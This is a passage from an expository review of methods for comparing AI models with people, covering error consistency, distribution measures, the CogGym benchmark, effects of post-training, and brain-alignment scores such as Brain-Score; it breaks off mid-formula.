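People might also change how they think about their own minds. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. Someone might infer this from how much a chatbot talks like a person. People could then routinely describe memory and speech with terms such as "training data", "hallucination" and "next-token prediction", much as they once borrowed terms from clockwork and computers.

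The belief that people think like language models is the reverse of Da Pelo and colleagues' ascription fallacy, and both mistakes treat similar output as proof of a similar process. Capraro accepts that some comparisons are fair, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. Whether human thinking resembles language models in other ways is still an open question, so the belief is a bias only when someone adopts it without good evidence.

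Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has, and presents its possible harms as hypotheses. One is that employers who see workers as producers of text will find them easier to replace. Another is that people will hold each other less responsible for their actions. Capraro also suggests that knowing more about how models work might make people less likely to hold the belief, and that nurses, therapists and others whose work depends on more than words may resist it.

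If the belief did spread, it could affect the comparisons. Nisbett and Wilson found that people often explain their own behaviour with common theories. If "I was just predicting the next word" became one of those theories, participants might give it as a reason, and their explanations would sound more like a description of a language model even if their reasoning had not changed. Capraro proposes experiments that vary people's exposure to language models and then measure how they describe human thought. To find out whether their thinking had changed, researchers would also have to give participants a task like the four cards and see which ones they turned over.

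## Measuring likeness in behaviour

Accuracy is a poor guide to likeness. If a person and a model each get 80 out of 100 sums right, they may have missed the same 20 sums or a completely different 20. Once researchers have chosen the people to compare a model with, they can check whether it gets the same questions wrong as those people, whether it gives each answer as often as they do, and whether its average answers rise and fall with theirs. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

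### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested whether people and image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures. Their measure is

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of questions that two test-takers both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their mistakes were unrelated. Two accurate test-takers agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so the formula subtracts expected agreement from observed agreement. Social scientists already used the same formula, called Cohen's kappa, to compare two people's ratings.

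Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64 questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) and both wrong on 4, so expected agreement is 0.68. If the model misses the same 20 questions as the person, they agree on all 100 and error consistency is (1 − 0.68)/0.32, or 1. If it misses 20 other questions, they agree only on the 60 that both get right, and error consistency is (0.60 − 0.68)/0.32, or −0.25. If it misses 10 of the same questions and 10 others, they agree on 80 and error consistency is 0.375.

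In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved that when a model and a person are equally accurate, their error consistency equals the share of results one would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap. A model would score 0.375 by copying the person's results on 37.5% of the questions and working independently on the rest.

In one of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, people and networks sorted 1,280 pictures into 16 categories, such as cars and dogs. Each picture had the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored only 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50, which means the two networks made much the same mistakes.

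Geirhos and colleagues regard shared mistakes as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since different strategies can produce the same behaviour. Low error consistency is therefore evidence against a shared strategy, but high error consistency does not establish one.

A difference in accuracy can also produce low scores. Suppose the person gets 80 of 100 questions right and the model gets 98, and the model's two mistakes are among the person's 20. Their mistakes overlap as much as these scores allow, but error consistency is only about 0.15. A model that gets everything right scores 0 regardless of the person's accuracy. This is a serious limitation now that models often do better than people, and Klein and colleagues recommend tests on which accuracy is around 75% and never above 90%.

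They also recommend at least 1,000 questions. With 400, the margin of uncertainty spans about 0.2, which is roughly as large as the gap between people and machines that researchers were trying to measure. Klein and colleagues reanalysed earlier results for 52 image models and confirmed that people agree with one another more than with models, but they could not reliably separate any model from its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten models could have been second best.

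Some newer models share more mistakes with people. In Kang and colleagues' test with questions about images, the highest agreement between a model and the majority of participants was about 0.4. One participant's agreement with the majority of the others was 0.63 when people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The pictures and the task differ from those used in 2020, so the increase from 0.068 doesn't measure progress. Each majority was also calculated from only four to nine people.

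Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer under particular viewing conditions, such as after seeing an image for 80 milliseconds. The instruction changed 9% to 60% of answers, depending on the model, but brought them no closer to the answers of people in that condition. People's accuracy differed by 14 points between the conditions, while no model's differed by more than 3.

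### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Error consistency needs a correct answer. When there is none, researchers can compare people's response distribution with that of repeated model runs. A common measure for multiple-choice questions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

divergence = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)],

where P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's, M is the average of the two, and H is uncertainty in bits, calculated as for the four cards (−Σ p log₂ p). The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

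Suppose 70% of people think a joke is funny, 30% don't, and a model always says that it is. The average distribution is 85% to 15%, with an uncertainty of 0.61 bits. People's uncertainty is 0.88 bits and the model's is 0, which average to 0.44, so the divergence is 0.61 − 0.44, or about 0.17 bits.

A model that answered by tossing a coin would diverge by only 0.03 bits. A model that reversed people's opinion, calling the joke funny 30% of the time, would diverge by 0.12 bits, less than the model that always gives the majority answer. The measure heavily penalises models that never vary their answers, so readers of these scores should also check which answer the model prefers.

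For answers on a slider, researchers often use the earth mover's distance, which is how far responses would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If half the participants rate a remark 20 out of 100 and half rate it 80, a model that always answers 50 matches their average. But every human answer is 30 points away from the model's, so the distance is 0.30 of the scale.

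### Average answers and split-half reliability

Many studies compare only average answers. For each question, researchers pair the average human response x with the average model response y, then calculate the correlation

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the questions. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in people's averages that a straight-line relation with the model's averages accounts for.

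A model can get a high R² even when its answers differ from people's. If people's averages on three questions are 20, 50 and 80, a model that answers 40, 50 and 60 gets a perfect R² of 1, although its answers are much closer to the middle. A model that answers 80, 50 and 20 also gets 1, because squaring the correlation removes its minus sign. R² also does not reflect disagreement among people.

People's averages depend partly on who happened to take part, so even an ideal model would fall short of 1. Split-half reliability estimates how far short. Researchers divide the participants into two random halves, correlate the halves' average answers, and repeat this with many different divisions. Because half a group gives a noisier average than the whole group, they then apply the Spearman–Brown correction:

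reliability of the whole group = 2r / (1 + r).

If the halves correlate at 0.93, the corrected correlation is 1.86/1.93, or 0.96, and its square is 0.93. That is roughly the R² to expect between this group's averages and those of a second group of the same size from the same population. One person's answers would usually match the group's averages much less closely, so a model can fall below this R² and still predict the averages better than most individuals would.

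### CogGym

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built CogGym, the broadest test that uses these measures, from 258 published experiments in 100 papers. More than 30 laboratories contributed. The experiments concern everyday reasoning, such as what someone believes, who is to blame for an accident, or where a ball will roll. Many involve questions with no correct answer.

Wu and colleagues rewrote every experiment in a single format that software can turn into a web page for people or a prompt for a model. An AI agent drafted each conversion and a researcher compared it with the original, which took about an hour per experiment. People and models therefore get nearly the same instructions, pictures and response options. Wu and colleagues ran 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, ten times on each question.

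The table gives the average R² with people's mean answers:

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average of the models tested | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Best model where human reliability is known | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Human reference (split-half) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score in all three formats. Comparing its video score of 0.43 with the human reference of 0.92 overstates how close Gemini comes, because the two figures cover different experiments. Only 179 of the 258 experiments had enough individual responses to estimate reliability, and Gemini scored 0.23 on the video experiments among them. Only Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models have video scores.

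Some of the worst mismatches between models and people involve simple questions. In one experiment, a program of unknown design had produced 15, 39 and 35, and people judged whether it was likely to produce 41. Two of 11 said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes every time, because all the numbers are odd. In another, Fred said that a new laptop cost $51. People suspected that he wasn't being literal and gave that price a probability of about 19%, while Gemini gave it 100%. When a cloth covered a bicycle, 97% of people could tell what was underneath, but the three models almost always chose a table. These cases are not typical, because Wu and colleagues picked them for their severity.

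Gemini matched people least well on physical reasoning, with an average of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. But an experiment's topic did not reliably predict the result. The same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another from the same paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to match people poorly on the same experiments, much as the image networks of 2020 resembled one another more than they resembled people.

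Larger models matched people better. Among models whose size is public, the correlation between R² and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.81 on text. Newer models also did better, but newer models tend to be larger. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues fitted

R² = b₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ × release date + error.

Size mattered in all three formats. After adjustment for size, release date made no significant difference on text or images and added only about 0.026 a year on video. The analysis covers only models with downloadable weights, so it cannot show how much improved training methods contributed to the leading closed models.

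Over the same two years, scores on mathematics, coding and science tests rose much faster. Wu and colleagues suggest that current training suits subjects in which a computer can check the answer, which it cannot do for how much blame a person deserves. The comparison is rough, because an R² of 0.59 and a score of 59% on a mathematics test measure different things.

### Checks on the CogGym results

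A low match could also mean that the original human data were unreliable or that the conversion changed the task. Wu and colleagues therefore reran 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new participants, counting anyone who took part in two experiments twice. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The replication supports the claim that Gemini differs from people, but it suggests a smaller gap than the split-half figures do. New participants, recruited at another time, matched the original participants less closely than the two halves of the original group matched each other. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini came closer to the original averages than the new participants did.

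The papers might also have been in the models' training data. To test this, Wu and colleagues showed models the materials of 175 experiments without any identifying details and asked for the title of the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 correctly (17%) and Claude Opus 4.7 named five. In separate checks of these two models and Gemini 3 Flash, none matched people significantly better on the experiments whose titles it recalled more accurately. This makes large-scale memorisation less likely, but a model could have learned a paper's findings without being able to recall its title.

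When Wu and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly, its answers varied less than people's. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus only 10%. They therefore asked each model to predict how a group of people would answer, and compared that prediction with the real distribution of answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the best models scored 0.10 on text, 0.15 on images and 0.25 on video, compared with human references of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.07.

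A model that predicts people's disagreement well need not behave as people do. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, using its own repeated answers instead of its predictions raised the median distance on text from 0.11 to 0.29. Spreading answers evenly over all the options gives an average of 0.28. Someone who wants a forecast of a survey can use the predictions, but someone who wants simulated participants has to look at the repeated answers. (The figures are also hard to compare with other studies. The main text of *COGGYM* calls the multiple-choice measure a divergence and its appendix calls it a distance, which is the square root. The joke example's 0.17 bits would become 0.41.)

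CogGym also leaves out much of human behaviour. It does not measure response times, and it has no repeated games, conversations or tasks in which the next question depends on the last answer. A model could match people in every CogGym experiment and still learn from its mistakes in a way no person would.

### Whether better models become less human-like

A model that stops making people's systematic mistakes becomes less like people. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, found this pattern in early models. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer, and wrote new versions that models could not have memorised. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The tempting price for the rice cooker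 is $160, but the correct price is $80.

Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that people often give. The earliest models, such as GPT-1, were too weak to make this mistake and mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 86.7% of 150 such questions and the right answer to 5.3%. GPT-4 got 98.6% right.

GPT-3 did far worse on the test than people do, making the same kind of mistake but much more often. Shane Frederick, who devised the test, reported in 2005 that 3,428 participants answered an average of 1.24 of the three original questions correctly, or 41%. A model with a human-like distribution of responses would score between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

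The reason for the sudden improvement is unclear. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that ChatGPT models solved most of these questions even when the researchers prevented them from writing out their reasoning. The models may have developed good intuitions, or they may have seen enough similar puzzles in training.

On a test made of trick questions, a more accurate model will almost always be less human-like. For CogGym, Wu and colleagues instead chose experiments on which people do nearly as well as possible. Only 11 of the 258 experiments had published accuracy figures. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers matched theirs, with a correlation of 0.72.

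Wu and colleagues rightly conclude that Gemini's low match on these tasks does not come from superhuman ability. But with only 11 experiments, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.93. Gemini was also no more accurate than people overall, so the check can't show what happens when a model far surpasses them.

A much larger study separates two stages of training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. They measured likeness by the probability a model gave to the answer each person actually chose,

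score = −average of log p(the person's answer),

so lower is better. It is the same calculation as the loss in pre-training, applied to participants' answers instead of ordinary text.

Models with only pre-training became more human-like with each generation. The further training that turns them into assistants made them less human-like, and this reduction grew from 0.02 standard deviations for the Qwen2 models to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but they appeared in almost every comparison, including those with models from other developers. They were largest in experiments on reasoning and language.

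Overconfidence doesn't fully explain why assistants are less like people than the same models before further training. If the assistants were only overconfident, their most probable answer would still match people's as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often. They could test only models whose developers release both the earlier version and the assistant, which excludes the leading closed models. Further training can also increase likeness if that is its aim, as with Centaur.

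The results of CogGym and of Binz and colleagues can both be right. A newer assistant may match people better than an older one because it started from a better pre-trained model, even though its later training reduced its likeness to people more. The tasks also matter, because training for correct answers should reduce likeness most where people's answers are systematically wrong and least where people do well.

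Developers also train models towards the answers people prefer, and this can reduce likeness even when no question has a correct answer. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, point out that people may want an assistant to be more patient and thorough than they are themselves. In the ideal case, training on preferences changes the probability of each answer to

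new probability ∝ human probability × exp(reward / β),

where the reward reflects how much people like the answer and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point.

Suppose 70% of people would answer a question briefly and 30% thoroughly, and a model matches those proportions. If training then gives thorough answers four times the weight because people prefer them, the ratio of brief to thorough answers becomes 70 to 120, and the model answers thoroughly 63% of the time. The model no longer matches how people answer, even though people wrote every answer and made every judgement. Yuan and colleagues found the same effect when they trained Qwen and Llama models on answers from online forums. The more strongly they weighted the answers by preference, the lower the probability the models assigned to new human answers. Favouring unpopular answers or assigning the same weights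 at random had a similar effect, so the cause is the unequal weighting itself.

Accuracy and likeness sometimes go together. The most accurate model in Kang and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 93.5% of the image questions right, compared with people's best of 81.0%. Its mistakes overlapped most with those of people who had read the question first and taken their time. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared small models with people on code deliberately made hard to read. Models trained to reason before answering tended to have difficulty with the same tasks as people, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while the other models' difficulties were almost unrelated to people's. But the most accurate model was not the one whose difficulties matched people's most closely.

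### Giving people and models a fair test

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is what they are able to do under good conditions. A student may fail an exam because of panic despite knowing the subject, or pass by cheating without knowing it. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that the distinction matters when researchers compare people with machines. In Ying and colleagues' summary of the point, differences in how researchers give a task to people and to machines can hide what either is capable of.

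In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) criticise researchers for readily suspecting that a model has passed a test without the underlying ability, but seldom suspecting that a model has failed despite having it. They call it "auxiliary oversight" when researchers overlook some additional demand that caused the failure.

A researcher can test a model's grammar by showing it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and asking which is better English, or by checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the second method often gives better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a model may fail at it while still following the grammatical rule.

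Instructions can make just as much difference. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "the keys that the man by the doors is holding are rusty". But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, according to Millière and Rathkopf, even on sentences with more nested clauses than people had been tested on.

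It isn't always clear which demands of a test are part of the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on analogies between strings of letters, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly unless they could run a program. People also have to count, but they can look back at the rearranged alphabet as they do.

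A researcher could explain away any failure in this way, so the explanation needs to be tested separately. If counting is the obstacle, a model that gets help with counting should solve the analogies. The effect of time to think can be tested in the same way. The strongest reasoning models in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* beat people at reading obscure code, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers limited how much they could write before answering, as a person's might on long sums without pen and paper.

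How much help it is fair to give a model depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher who wants to find out what the model can do has good reason to remove every irrelevant obstacle. A company that wants simulated customers needs to know how the model answers the prompt it will actually use, so any failure with that prompt counts, whatever the cause.

Researchers may also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing people's slips as irrelevant. The obvious remedy is to test people on the same questions, as CogGym does. Its human reference is also below 1.

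Millière and Rathkopf describe another bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", in which a researcher denies that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person uses that method. For them, the method must work on new sums, which rules out a table of memorised answers. Their argument is about competence, so a network that is good at addition may still be a poor model of how people add.

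One case in CogGym shows how easily a difference in behaviour can mislead. In a picture, pirates land on an island and walk straight to the place where they dig, passing close to a map without picking it up. People infer that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, and rate this at 82 out of 100 on average. GPT-5.2 gave an average of 36, but its explanation described the pirates as making a detour to fetch the map. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered between 80 and 85 in the runs where it described the route correctly, and between 20 and 30 in others. The models may reason about the pirates much as people do but misread the picture, so their low ratings don't necessarily show a failure to understand what others know. A researcher could test this by describing the route in words.

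## Comparing what happens inside models and people

A person and a model can give the same answer for different reasons. Both may say that a photograph shows a horse, the person after seeing the animal and the model after detecting a watermark that appeared on many horse pictures in its training data. They will agree until someone shows them a horse without the watermark. Researchers can look for such differences in advance by controlling which features a picture has, or by comparing the model's internal states with people's judgements and brain activity.

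### Same ratings, different faces

In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu et al. (2021) at the University of Glasgow tested whether networks that match people's judgements of faces also use the same features as people. They generated faces with a program that let them set the 3D shape and skin texture separately. Fourteen people looked at six random faces at a time, picked the one most like a particular colleague and rated how similar it was. They did this 1,800 times for each of four colleagues.

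The researchers also trained five networks with the same basic design on about three million generated faces, each for a different task. Two learned to identify 2,004 people, and one of these also learned to predict properties such as age and sex. Another learned to group pictures of the same person. The last two learned to compress and rebuild a picture, with one always rebuilding the face from the front, whatever the original angle.

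For each participant, Daube and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the person's ratings from a network's internal states. The network that rebuilt a front view of each face predicted the ratings best. Its predictions also overlapped, trial by trial, with those made directly from face shape, so it had captured the information people were using. Skin texture did not predict people's ratings.

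A much simpler method, which only summarised the pixels of each picture, did almost as well. But this method failed when the researchers turned the faces 30 degrees to either side. A new group of 12 people could still recognise the colleagues, and the network that rebuilt frontal faces came closest to their performance. With only the original ratings, the researchers might have concluded that people recognise a face by something like comparing pixels.

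Daube and colleagues also used the ratings to infer the face that each person or network seemed to be matching against. According to SciTechDaily's *Developing Artificial Intelligence That “Thinks” Like Humans* (2021), a network that correctly named 2,000 people was matching against a heavily caricatured face. Philippe Schyns, the senior author, warned that such a system can falsely appear to work as people do and then fail in untested circumstances.

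The study used only four people's faces, and its predictions depended on formulas fitted to each participant. The researchers could not read ratings directly off the networks without this fitting. The best network therefore contained the information people use, but may not have combined it in the same way.

### Tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis is a more general way to compare a model with people. Researchers check which items the model and people each treat as similar, without needing to know which features matter. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the method step by step.

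The researcher first chooses a set of items, such as photographs of a dog, a lizard, a fern and a sofa, and finds out how different each pair is for people. One way is to ask them for ratings. Another is to record their brain activity in a scanner, which measures changes in blood flow in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each photograph then produces a list of numbers, one per voxel, and a common measure of the difference between two lists is

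distance = 1 − r,

where r is the correlation between them. If the dog produces 1, 2 and 3 in three voxels and the lizard produces 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, because the pattern is the same and only its strength differs. If the sofa produces 3, 2 and 1, its distance from both animals is 2, the largest possible.

The researcher then does the same for the model, using the activity of the units in one of its layers instead of voxels. Suppose people rate differences from 0 to 10 and the two sets of distances look like this:

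| Pair | Distance for people | Rank | Distance in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and lizard | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Lizard and fern | 6 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Dog and fern | 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Dog and sofa | 8 | 4 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Fern and sofa | 9 | 5 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Lizard and sofa | 10 | 6 | 0.8 | 6 |

People put the two animals closest together. The model puts the lizard closest to the fern, perhaps because both are green, and the dog close to the sofa, perhaps because both photographs were taken indoors. The last step is to correlate the two sets of ranks:

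rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Here Σd² is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4, or 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. With only six pairs, that could easily be chance. Real studies use far more items, and a set of 92 pictures gives 4,186 pairs.

With this method, researchers don't have to decide which unit in the model corresponds to which part of the brain. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, an introductory paper, compares it to studying the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which may be alike even though the cities differ enormously in size.

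Nili and colleagues recommend comparing ranks because nobody knows whether a distance that is twice as large in the model should also be twice as large in a brain scan. The method of comparing ranks can also affect which model scores best. In a simulation where they knew which model was correct, the formula above ranked two wrong models ahead of it. Those models divided the pictures into categories and predicted many equal distances. A different rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, ranked the correct model first.

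A high correlation means that the model and people separate largely the same items, but they may use different features to do so. If every animal in the set appears outdoors and every piece of furniture indoors, a model that detects only backgrounds will still separate animals from furniture, as people do.

### Predicting brain activity from a model

Researchers can also use a model's internal states to predict brain activity directly. For each voxel or nerve cell, they fit a regression,

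predicted activity = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where each z is the activity of one unit in the model when it processes a picture, and the weights w and the constant b are chosen to fit the recordings. Because a layer may have thousands of units, researchers usually add a penalty for large weights. They then use the formula to predict responses to pictures they left out, and correlate the predictions with the real recordings.

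Unlike a comparison of distances, a regression can change how much each unit counts. Suppose two of a layer's 1,000 units respond to living things and the rest respond to texture. The distances in that layer will mostly reflect texture, so they will match people's poorly. A regression can put nearly all the weight on the two units and accurately predict a brain region that responds to living things. This shows that the information is present in the model, even if the model hardly uses it.

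The score also depends on how much brain data researchers have. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared the effects of training the network on more pictures, training it on brain recordings, and using more recordings to fit the regression. Adding recordings for the regression raised scores the most, although this does not change the network.

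*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) separates two claims. If a model's states predict brain activity better than a simple baseline, they contain relevant information. To attribute the predictions to that particular model, researchers must also show that it predicts better than controls matched on factors such as timing and capacity. The same caution applies to Centaur, whose makers reported that fine-tuning on human behaviour made its internal states better predictors of brain activity.

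Even a perfect model would not predict the recordings perfectly, because the same picture produces somewhat different recordings each time. A noise ceiling is an estimate of the score a perfect model would get, much as split-half reliability is for average answers. If a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.5, researchers often divide the first by the second and report 0.8.

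Nili and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the ceiling for tables of distances. The upper estimate compares each person's table with the average of everyone's, and is too high because that average includes the person's own table. Leaving that table out of the average gives the lower estimate, which is too low because the average is then based on fewer people. A model that reaches a ceiling of 0.3 may be perfect, or the data may be too poor to show its flaws.

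### Brain-Score and its critics

Brain-prediction scores became popular after Daniel Yamins and colleagues published studies in 2013 and 2014 of networks trained to recognise objects. They found that these networks responded to pictures somewhat as nerve cells do in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. One such network matched the cells better than a network trained directly to predict the cells' responses. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to match the cells better, which raised the hope that engineers would produce good models of vision as a by-product of their ordinary work.

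Brain-Score, a public ranking launched in 2018, compares neural networks with brains and behaviour. Anyone can submit a network, and the site scores it on private data from dozens of experiments. Klein and colleagues later found that the top ten models' scores were too close to rank them reliably.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, reject the conclusion that neural networks are the best models of human vision. That conclusion rests on how accurately the networks classify photographs and how well they predict people's errors and brain activity. They object that none of these tests shows which features produce the predictions. For example, a dog's shape and its fur nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs, so a network that responds to fur can predict activity in a brain region that responds to shape. They add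 that the networks explain almost none of the results of psychologists' controlled experiments on vision, and they want modellers to concentrate on explaining those results.

The journal printed 29 commentaries. Martin Schrimpf, who had led the work on Brain-Score, co-wrote one complaining that the critics disputed the leading models without offering an alternative, and that they avoided public benchmarks. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, replied that one network's failure does not count against all networks, because researchers can use them to express many hypotheses. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended deep networks as a general framework for studying both the overall landscape of human cognition and individual psychological effects.

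Others accepted much of the criticism. In *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, Summerfield and Thompson (2023) wanted to keep deep learning but give networks tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding a scene and preparing a skilled action. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) agreed that networks often rival human accuracy while using quite different strategies, and reported that the problem was getting worse as networks grew.

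Bowers and colleagues replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023) that they had never asked anyone to abandon neural networks, and that everyone expected these networks to be important to the field. They still argued that a model should explain vision, not just predict data, and that researchers were advertising successful predictions while playing down failures.

Asking for an alternative is fair if the aim is prediction, since many psychological theories cannot take a photograph as input. But it does not answer the objection about features, because the pixel method in the Glasgow study predicted people's ratings almost as well as the best method and was still a poor account of how people recognise faces.

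### Whether better models are still becoming more brain-like

Recent studies agree that improvements in AI no longer bring large improvements in predicting brain activity, but they disagree about whether the scores of vision models have levelled off or begun to fall. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that scores had fallen. On Brain-Score's recordings from monkeys, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, predicted the cells' responses better up to an accuracy of about 70%, where they explained about half of the variation. Above that level, more accurate networks did worse. On a second set of monkey recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people at ImageNet, did no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

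Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks use features that people don't. In an online game called ClickMe, people had marked the parts of pictures they considered most useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with the parts that most affected each network's decision. As networks became more accurate, agreement rose, peaked with a network that matched about half of the variation in people's marks, and then dropped sharply. The more accurate networks often relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

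*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a more favourable result from 594 vision models and 36 language models. Models that performed better generally matched the brain more closely, although the gains shrank as performance rose. Gokce and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared more than 600 vision models with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. The match improved with more training and then levelled off. Training on more pictures helped more than adding parameters.

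Gokce and colleagues also found that a network's design matters most when the network has had little training. The brain-inspired CORnet-S scored well after training on very few pictures. Vision transformers, which have less built-in structure, started far behind but could overtake it with enough training. A similar earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), concluded that larger networks and datasets might be enough to match how people recognise objects, but would not produce better models of the visual brain.

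The groups used different recordings and different sets of models, which may explain why one found a fall and the others a plateau. All of these studies need access to a model's internal states, so they provide little evidence about the leading closed models.

High scores have also become less informative. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 models with scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. Models with different designs, training data and tasks got practically the same scores. With regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. That is possible because the other person's scan is noisy, while a model's states are not. Scores based on comparing distances instead showed no such sign of having reached their limit.

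Höfling and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test. Suppose a brain region in one person has similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with three regions in another person. A layer of a model might have a similarity of 0.5 with the first region, but 0.2 and 0.4 with the other two. On the usual score, the layer matches the first region as well as a human brain does. But the two lists of three numbers have a correlation of only 0.05, so the layer relates to the rest of the brain quite differently. The lists for human brain regions were very stable from person to person, and even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the usual scores may be enough to choose a tool for predicting brain activity, but that a claim about similar computation needs stronger evidence.

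How closely language models resemble people depends on the measure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) calls language models the best available models of the brain's language network, the regions that process words and sentences. But it also cites evidence that larger models are worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. People slow down at unexpected words, and a larger model may predict more of the words than people do.

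### Training models on similarity judgements

If models separate items differently from people, developers can train them towards the human pattern. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They noticed that vision models often capture fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, but not broad ones. One standard model, for example, placed lizards close to plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

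Their human data came from an existing collection called THINGS, in which 12,340 people had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. It contains 4.7 million answers but only 1,854 pictures, too few to train a large model well. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore first used it to adjust a "teacher", an existing model called SigLIP that had learned to match pictures with text. They left the network itself alone and learned a single transformation of its output, so that similarities between pictures predicted people's choices:

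P(dog and lizard belong together) = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + exp(S₃)],

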